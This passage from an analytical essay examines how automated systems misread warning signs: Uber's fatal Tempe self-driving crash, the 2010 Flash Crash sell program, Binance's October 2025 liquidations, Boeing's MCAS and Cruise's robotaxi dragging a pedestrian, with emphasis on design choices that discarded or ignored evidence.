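An emergency, by definition, already required more braking than the system allowed, and waiting a second brought the car closer to the hazard. The car could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the situation had improved, for example because a pedestrian had moved or the software had revised its estimate. If a real hazard stayed in place or kept coming, the car gave an alert and slowed gently.

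Uber relied on the operator to act during the one-second suppression, but she heard no alert when it began. According to the final report, the alert came at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum reported instead that the software alerted her and handed back control when the suppression began.

Suppression probably did less harm in this crash than the name suggests. On the same simplified assumptions, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the figure Uber later adopted, the speed at impact would have been under 25 mph. The most harmful mistake was the series of wrong predictions in the preceding four seconds.

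The fear of needless braking had some basis. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not report how many of those test cars had braked unnecessarily. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking to make a crash less severe, which removed a layer of protection.

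### The operator

Uber's design depended on the operator to catch whatever the software missed. Footage from a camera facing her shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had put her phone there, and it was streaming a television show. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the system, but the tablet's data show no interaction.

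Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, so darkness does not explain the crash. The NTSB acknowledged that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a curve, but calculated that such a driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

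That calculation seems cautious. It reserves about 2 seconds for braking, the time the car needed to stop from 44 mph. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at constant speed in the same time, so in theory full braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact would have been enough. Real brakes and drivers need somewhat longer.

The website Visual Expert broadly agrees with the NTSB's analysis but argues that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg, and that the operator should not have faced charges. Two seconds is little time to notice an unexpected pedestrian at night and react, so the argument is plausible for an ordinary driver who looked up late. It is weaker for someone whose only job was to watch, and who was instructed to keep her hands above the wheel and a foot over the brake.

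Uber had reason to know that operators were not watching properly. Every test car had cameras, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. Its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine of them. In autumn 2017 it removed the second person who had sat in each car to note unusual events. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

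### The safety system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

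Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulation the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In many of these runs the car did not need to stop, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear.

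Volvo's figures are probably optimistic because the company tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo designed the pedestrian function to work. However, Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, found independent support for Volvo's results when it recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model, the same speed and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

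Unlike Uber's software, the Volvo system braked hard even when it could not prevent a crash. The NTSB pointed out that by switching it off, Uber removed a function that its own software did not fully replace.

### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation contributed by not sufficiently overseeing automated vehicle testing.

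The probable cause statement does not name the software's rules, which appear instead in the findings. There, the Board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk of the system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The order reflects the car's status as a test vehicle. Everyone expected the software to make mistakes, so the safety of the tests depended on the person in the driver's seat and the company that supervised her. The findings are more useful than the probable cause for understanding why the machine carried on as normal.

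### Whether the failure lay in recognition or in design

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) responded to a press account published shortly before the final report. He argued that a decent hazard identification, the stage of a safety analysis in which engineers list what could go wrong, would have flagged both the unsuitable categories and the loss of trajectories. He found it hard to believe that the software had no category for a pedestrian outside a crossing, since pedestrians are a well-known class of vulnerable road user. He was more lenient about the decisions on braking, because running two braking systems at once means analysing every way they might interact, which he called a monster task, and frequent braking for imaginary hazards can cause rear-end collisions.

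Ladkin slightly overstated the problem with the categories, since the software did have a pedestrian label that applied anywhere. The rest of the evidence supports him. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect people crossing mid-block. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. In ISO 21448's terms, this was a known scenario. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

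Engineers working on an experimental system have many possible faults to consider, so any single fault looks easier to find in hindsight than it was. But they could have found the problem with tracking history without foreseeing a woman with a bicycle, by asking what the software would do if it misclassified an object or kept changing the object's classification, and then working through the rules to see the result. This was an obvious question, because a system under development was certain to make classification errors.

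Two other engineers on the list doubted whether the car should depend on labels. Driscoll (2019), of Honeywell, suggested that only two classes matter: objects that pose a collision hazard and objects a car can safely hit, such as plastic bags. Bishop (2019), of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote that classifying objects correctly every time is very hard and that a mistake could be fatal. For maximum safety, he wanted a simple system that detects a warm object, measures its distance and speed, predicts its position and reacts if a collision is possible.

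The rough projection above suggests that Bishop's method would have worked in Tempe, with about 1.8 seconds to spare before the car had to brake. But the method can't predict that a person standing at the curb will step out, because she has no speed to extrapolate. The car needs a label to allow for that chance. Driscoll's two classes also require the software to tell a plastic bag from something solid. Bishop's scheme would ignore cold, static objects outside the planned path, which resembles Uber's rule for "other" objects. That rule was dangerous in Tempe because the software had classed a walking woman as static after discarding the positions that showed her walking.

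Better recognition might have saved Herzberg, since the software could predict a mid-block crossing by someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian. But any such system will sometimes fail to recognize what it detects, and Uber's rules made each failure worse by discarding measurements that did not depend on the label. On this evidence, the engineers are right that the main fault was in the design.

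### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then, its software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point. Uber had also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's safety system now stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

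At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, which would have prevented the crash.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the new rules than it looks. The newer software recognised Herzberg, so the test did not show how it would handle an object it could not identify. It also included other improvements, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. A better test would have forced the labels to change as they did on the night of the crash and checked whether the car still predicted the collision.

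Uber also told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. Its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car can wait much longer before it has to brake, so the result is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where Uber had first thought the suppression necessary.

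## Signs read as something familiar: the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded measurements that would have predicted the collision. A program can also use a sign that a situation is new but respond as it would on an ordinary day. During the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program selling US stock-index futures sped up because trading was heavy, although few buyers were holding on to the contracts they bought. Share indices already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

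### Futures, market makers and liquidity

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so an investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as insurance against a fall in share prices. The E-mini trades on an electronic exchange that CME Group operates in Chicago.

Market makers are firms that offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices. They try to resell what they buy within minutes or seconds. A market is liquid if someone can sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much, which requires buyers who want to keep what they buy. Nobody can directly measure how many such buyers there are, so traders often judge liquidity by trading volume, the number of contracts that change hands. Volume is easy to measure and usually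 higher in more liquid markets.

### The sell order

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the SEC. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held. The regulators did not name the seller, but the press identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. Worries about European debt had already unsettled investors. Since the morning, the total value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

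The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Financial Planning, a trade magazine, reported that the trader had chosen it from a pull-down menu and that such programs can also account for price and time. Andrei Kirilenko, then a senior economist at the CFTC, told the magazine that it was "an unfortunate selection" in a market already under stress.

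The E-mini had seen only two single-day sales of that size or larger in the previous 12 months, one of them by the same fund group. For that earlier sale, the group combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. The program used that day followed its rule, unlike the software at the brokerage Knight Capital two years later, which sent out orders nobody intended.

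The rule to sell a fixed share of volume usually keeps a seller from pushing the price down, because the seller trades slowly in a quiet market and faster in a busy one. CME Group (2010) defended the order on this ground, saying it was "designed to dynamically adapt to market liquidity". But the rule adapted to volume, and the regulators pointed out that high volume does not reliably indicate liquidity, especially when prices are volatile.

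### How rising volume sped up the selling

The first buyers were probably market makers and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and hold contracts only briefly. According to the CFTC and SEC, the high-frequency traders together built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely held more than three or four thousand between them, a small fraction of what the fund group wanted to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, in competition with the sell program.

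Few other buyers appeared, so the high-frequency traders began rapidly buying and reselling contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the market's volume, but their combined position grew by only about 200 contracts.

A simplified example shows what this does to a rule based on volume. Suppose that investors who intend to keep their contracts buy 1,000 a minute throughout, while short-term traders pass contracts around faster and faster:

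| Minute | Bought by investors who keep them | Passed among short-term traders | Total volume | Program sells in the next minute (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 39,000 | 40,000 | 3,600 |

In minute 2, investors buy all 900 contracts the program sells. In minute 3 it sells 1,800, which leaves short-term traders with 800 they don't want, and in minute 4 it leaves them with another 2,600. To get rid of these, they cut their prices and trade more among themselves, which raises the volume again. Demand from investors has not changed, but the program is selling four times as fast as at the start.

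The selling can even feed itself. If each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades within the minute, and other business adds a constant volume *B*, then the program's sales *S* follow this rule:

*S*(next minute) = 0.09 × (*B* + *k* × *S*(this minute))

With *B* at 10,000 and *k* at 5, sales settle at about 1,640 contracts a minute. If *k* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, sales keep growing until the order is complete. The regulators did not estimate *k*, and volume on 6 May also rose for other reasons, so the formula illustrates the danger but does not prove that the program reached that point.

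### Which signs the rule used

The CFTC and SEC's figures show how much evidence of trouble there was by 2:45 p.m.:

| Sign | What happened | Did the rule use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then 1.7% in 15 seconds | No |
| Waiting buy orders | Fell to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level | No |
| Repeated trading among the same firms | 27,000 contracts traded for a net purchase of about 200 | Only as volume |
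| Speed of the program's own selling | On course for 20 minutes, against more than five hours for the earlier sale | No |
| Volume | Rose sharply | Yes, as a reason to sell more |

Prices and waiting buy orders were in the exchange's public data feed, so a program with a price limit would have needed no new information. For these signs, the first question with the answer "no" is whether the software computed them. Repeated trading was much harder to detect because traders on the exchange are anonymous to each other, and only CME Group and the regulators could match trades to accounts. At best, the seller could have suspected it from a combination of rising volume, falling prices and disappearing buy orders.

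Volume data reached the decision rule and changed the program's behaviour, but in the wrong direction. The rule, as the regulators describe it, also had no point at which the program would pause for the trader to decide whether to continue.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., CME Group's Stop Logic software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is meant to prevent a cascade in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders, which push prices down further and trigger more. It does not have to identify who is selling or why. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest increased. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

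The regulators and the exchange, CME Group, agree that the pause helped. CME Group had an interest in saying so, and buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway, but prices hit their low immediately before the pause, which is strong evidence that it helped. The sell program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising quickly.

Individual shares had no equivalent pause. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, which protected each firm but left the market with fewer buyers. The CFTC and SEC counted over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny because the only buy orders left were stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers entered to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade at.

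Regulators then introduced a pause for shares as well. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the new rules required exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. Such pauses caused problems of their own in August 2015, when large numbers of them occurred.

### Whether the order caused the crash

CME Group denied that one customer's order was to blame. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume of 5.7 million. The seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the low, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a similar defence from Waddell & Reed, which argued that the market normally absorbs trades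 of that size easily and that the price rose during its own trade.

The percentages understate the order's importance because they measure it against total volume, the same misleading figure the program relied on. Much of that volume was short-term traders reselling what they had just bought. A better comparison is with others who sold without buying back. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, up to 44 percent of the net total of a little over 80,000 sold by all such sellers.

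The argument about rising prices is stronger. If the program's selling alone had been enough to crash the market, the roughly 40,000 contracts it sold after the low should have done so again. But buyers had returned by then. The earlier sale of similar size, which the fund group spread over hours, also caused no crash. The evidence suggests that the program did harm because it sold fast into a market with few lasting buyers, and that other sellers, who supplied more than half of the net selling, contributed too.

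Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, gave much the same explanation. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he said that too few parties were willing to buy the contracts and hold them for an extended period.

### High-frequency traders

Using exchange records that link each trade to an account, Kirilenko and three co-authors classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active in the E-mini that day as high-frequency traders. They found that these accounts behaved the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, buying or selling aggressively when prices were about to move and keeping their holdings close to a target.

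The high-frequency programs also responded routinely. The researchers concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made the fall steeper. They first softened it by buying, then sold alongside the investors who were trying to get out. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, adds that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale of the 75,000 contracts and so probably increased the sale's temporary effect on the price.

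### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, at the request of the United States. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, so that others misjudge supply or demand. They alleged that on 6 May 2010 his software kept large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours. These made up at least a fifth of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

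The 2010 report did not mention spoofing. The day after the arrest became public, CME Group (2015) repeated that its own analysis and the regulators' had both found that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is a generous reading of the regulators' report, because its account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

Sarao's guilty plea did not settle whether his orders helped cause the crash. Prosecutors said that he cancelled them at about 2:40 p.m., some five minutes before the low, and that he used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed. The orders did not trade, so they did not directly add to the volume that the fund group's program measured. But they could have pushed prices down and discouraged buyers, leaving a weaker market for the program to sell into.

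### Whether order flow gave a warning

If a measurable sign had appeared hours earlier, a trader or an exchange could have acted on it. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed such a sign, the *volume-synchronized probability of informed trading*, or VPIN. It rests on the idea that when trades are heavily one-sided, some traders probably know something that market makers don't, and market makers who keep losing money to them will withdraw. The calculation has three steps:

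1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, for example one-fiftieth of an average day's volume.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers, using price changes. If the price rose over a short interval, count most of the interval's volume as buying.
3. Take the difference between buying and selling in each bucket, ignoring its sign. Average it over the last 50 buckets and divide by the bucket size.

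If each of the 50 buckets held 1,000 contracts, 700 sold and 300 bought, the difference in each would be 400 and VPIN would be 0.4. According to *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World* (2012), by the same three researchers, VPIN on 6 May was in the top tenth of its historical range by 11:55 a.m. and in the top twentieth by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the sell program started, it had reached its highest level on record.

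Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, VPIN reached its record after the crash, and its apparent power to predict turbulence came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. They also found that the measure behaved in the opposite way when they used more standard methods to separate buying from selling. VPIN's inventors published a rejoinder, and later argued that knowing which side started a trade reveals little in fast markets, because well-informed traders often post an order and wait for others to trade with it.

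The earlier warnings would have been weak even if the inventors' calculations are right. A tenth of any measure's readings fall in its highest tenth, so a trader who stopped selling at every such reading would often have stopped when no crash followed. The important claim, that the measure reached a record just before the crash, depends on details of the calculation that the two sides could not agree on. The warning reverses when the researcher changes the method of classifying trades, so it is a poor basis for an automatic rule.

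### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Fifteen years later, automated systems at the crypto exchange Binance relied on another market figure, this time a price, that had stopped meaning what it usually meant. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs on China, and cryptocurrencies plunged. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reported that exchanges closed a record $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money.

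To borrow on an exchange, a customer deposits assets as collateral. If their value falls too far relative to the debt, the exchange's margin system sells them automatically, which is called liquidation. Binance accepted as collateral three tokens whose value should follow that of another asset. USDe, from a project called Ethena, is meant to stay at one dollar. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and SOL, and customers can redeem them at an official rate. But Binance valued the three tokens at the prices at which they traded on its own exchange.

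Suppose a customer has deposited 10,000 USDe and owes $7,000. At one dollar each, the tokens comfortably cover the debt. If the price on Binance drops to 65 cents, they are worth only $6,500, and the system sells them on that same exchange. The sale can push the price down further and trigger the next customer's liquidation.

The timeline in *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, shows USDe at about 65 cents on Binance between 21:42 and 21:51 UTC, and WBETH falling 80 percent from its proper value in under two minutes. The data firm 1Token gives a low of 430.65 for WBETH, while ether itself fell no lower than 3,435 that day.

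Better information was available elsewhere. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reported that USDe's price barely moved on Curve, another trading platform, and the newsletter Forward Guidance reported that Ethena kept redeeming the tokens for a dollar throughout. The order books were also a warning sign. Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?* found that over 95 percent of bitcoin orders on Binance had vanished between 21:13 and 21:22, and Kaiko, a market data firm, described order books on several exchanges that looked empty for minutes. When hardly anyone is buying, the latest price may reflect only a few forced sales, but the margin system used it as usual.

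Binance knew of the weakness before the crash. In a notice published on 6 October, Binance (2025) announced that it would start valuing WBETH and BNSOL at their official redemption rates "to minimise the risk of depegging" (a token losing its link to the asset behind it). ForkLog reported that the change was due on 14 October. After the crash, Binance brought it forward to 11 October. According to the notice, the old method combined WBETH's price in dollars with its price in ether multiplied by the dollar price of ether. This offered little protection because all of these prices came from Binance, so neither part was an independent check on the other. The notice did not cover USDe.

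Binance denied that the three tokens caused the wider crash. Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) reproduces its explanation that the market reached its low at 21:20 to 21:21 and the tokens lost their links only after 21:36. Galaxy's timeline broadly supports that order. In a later review, which MEXC summarises, Binance said that about 75 percent of the day's liquidations had taken place by 21:36. That figure comes from the company whose conduct is in question, but the timing makes it unlikely that the mispriced tokens started the crash. ForkLog relays a theory that attackers dumped $90 million of USDe to exploit the pricing method, but it remains unproven.

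Binance accepted responsibility for the effect on its own customers. It paid about $283 million to people whose collateral it had liquidated because of the distorted prices, and acknowledged in its review that its price indices had depended too heavily on its own order books. Some customers also could not protect their positions in time, because transfers within the exchange slowed between 21:18 and 21:51 under five to ten times the normal traffic.

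Valuing every token at its official redemption rate would also be dangerous, because the margin system would keep using that rate even if an issuer stopped redeeming its tokens and their real value collapsed. Comparing the redemption rate with prices on several exchanges could help distinguish a local shortage of buyers from a failing token. AMBCrypto reported that Binance has since improved its use of prices from other exchanges and tightened its limits on how far an index may deviate.

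## A standard procedure started by a wrong diagnosis: Boeing's MCAS and the Cruise robotaxi

The program that sold futures in the Flash Crash had only one way of behaving, but many automated systems have procedures for unusual events. Their safety then depends on identifying the event correctly. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading as if the nose were too high. It repeatedly pushed the nose down until the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian. Its software classed the event as a collision on the car's side, and the car pulled over with her underneath.

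### Angle of attack and the purpose of MCAS

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, because a climbing plane moves upwards as well as forwards:

angle of attack ≈ angle of the nose − angle of the flight path

If the nose points 8 degrees up and the plane climbs at 3 degrees, the angle of attack is about 5 degrees. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and the plane loses lift, which is called a stall. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

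Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produced lift ahead of the plane's centre of gravity, which tended to raise the nose further and made the control column feel lighter. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, describes its purpose as making the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose pointed too high.

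MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. This was a sensible response when the plane's nose really was too high.

### Two sensors, one of them in use

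A 737 measures the angle of attack with two vanes, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. A repair workshop had miscalibrated it before mechanics fitted it to the plane. According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, MCAS took data only from this sensor, and the same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight.

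Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 people on board. Both angle-of-attack sensors gave normal values at lift-off, but they began to differ ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right one never went above 15.3 degrees. The gap of about 59 degrees lasted until near the crash, according to the interim findings summarised in the Centre for Aviation's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

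The plane had recorded the disagreement between its sensors, which was a sign that the situation was not routine. Both vanes meet nearly the same air, so a nose that is too high raises both readings. A gap of 21 or 59 degrees therefore means that a sensor is wrong, but MCAS never compared the two readings.

A simple upper limit would also have exposed the Ethiopian sensor, because an airliner cannot climb away from a runway at an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees. It would not have exposed the Lion Air sensor, which would have turned a true value of 5 degrees into 26, which is possible in a stalled plane. A check based on the formula above would cover both, since the plane's instruments also measured the angle of the nose and the rate of climb. With the nose 8 degrees up, an angle of attack of 26 degrees means that the plane is descending at an angle of 18 degrees, and the altitude readings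 would contradict that at once. Gusts make such an estimate inaccurate by a few degrees, which is small compared with an error of 21.

### How one false reading caused repeated commands

A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also moved the stabiliser back. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, the software checked the angle of attack again and, if the reading was still high, ordered another full movement. It took no account of the previous activation, much as Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions when it gave the object a new label.

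On Lion Air 610, the captain countered the nose-down commands more than 20 times before the crew lost control. On Ethiopian 302, the pilots correctly cut electrical power to the stabiliser but later restored it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to Africanews (2022), the Ethiopian transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, blamed the repeated nose-down commands when she presented the final report.

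If the nose really had been too high, lowering it would have brought the reading back to normal. Instead, the reading triggered the same correction 20 times in a few minutes, which suggested that the software was correcting the wrong problem. The software could have used this evidence just by counting its own commands.

### Why the warning did not help

The MAX was supposed to show pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Both flights met that condition, but the alert did not appear on either. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on planes whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and these two airlines had not. Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, but the company decided that it did not endanger safety and left the correction for a later update.

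A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, because the display software could only show the pilots that the sensors disagreed, while the flight-control software went on using one of them. The alert might still have saved Lion Air 610. If the pilots on the previous flight had seen it, they could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a reason to examine the new sensor. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the findings of the Indonesian investigators, who listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors.

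The pilots had evidence of a fault, but it did not point to the source. The plane also uses the angle of attack to correct its speed and altitude readings, so one bad sensor disturbed several instruments. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), the left-hand speed and altitude readings began to deviate from the right-hand ones, and the left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran almost until the end of the flight. The pilots also faced a stabiliser that kept moving, and the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

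Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. The French agency BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian bureau's conclusions about MCAS but criticised its analysis of the crew, particularly for the minutes before MCAS first activated. The NTSB also found that the bureau's report paid too little attention to human performance. These objections concern whether the pilots could have saved the plane, not what the software could have worked out from its own sensors before any pilot had to act.

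### The redesign

In a statement on the Lion Air report in October 2019, Boeing described three changes:

1. MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the software stays off for the rest of the flight.
2. It activates only once for each high reading.
3. Its command has an upper limit, so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling the control column.

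The first change uses the sign of novelty directly and would have kept MCAS off on both flights. The other two limit the damage if the comparison misses a false reading, which can happen when two sensors are wrong in the same way. In 2008, water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, and held them at almost the same angle. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the plane crashed after its crew deliberately slowed it to test the stall protection.

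With only two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but cannot identify which. Boeing accepted this and made MCAS switch itself off when the sensors disagree, which is safe only because the plane can fly without MCAS.

### The crash in San Francisco

The Cruise crash has an unusually detailed record, but the company paid for most of it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on information from Cruise, which redacted many technical pages before publication. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines of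 the two reports and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, several findings are damaging to Cruise.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for more than a second, and threw her to the right. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

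The Cruise software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan already indicated a collision. The software checked whether either path crossed its own car's path, but not whether they crossed each other. It therefore did not treat the first collision as a sign that the next lane had become dangerous, and the car held its speed.

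Exponent wrote that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. The firm's own calculation makes this doubtful, because it found that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent's conclusion is more convincing for a human driver, who needs longer to react.

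### How a frontal impact became a side collision

After a crash, Cruise's software chose between two main responses based on what the car had hit, on which side, and how hard. For some collisions, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For less severe ones, it pulled over to the edge of the road to get out of traffic, which Cruise called an "outermost lane stop".

The software handled the first of these cautiously. It no longer tracked the woman as a pedestrian, but for this purpose it treated any object it could not identify as a vehicle as a person. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, had treated unidentified objects as stationary. Exponent concluded that the uncertain label had no effect on what the Cruise car did after the collision.

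The software got the point of impact wrong. It determined which side of the car had made contact from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It recorded a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

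The car was already in the outermost lane, so an outermost lane stop should have required no further movement. But the car's digital map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software searched for a better place to stop. The car would have stayed still if either the location or the map had been right.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

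### What the car recorded while it dragged her

Several sensors registered that something was wrong during those seconds:

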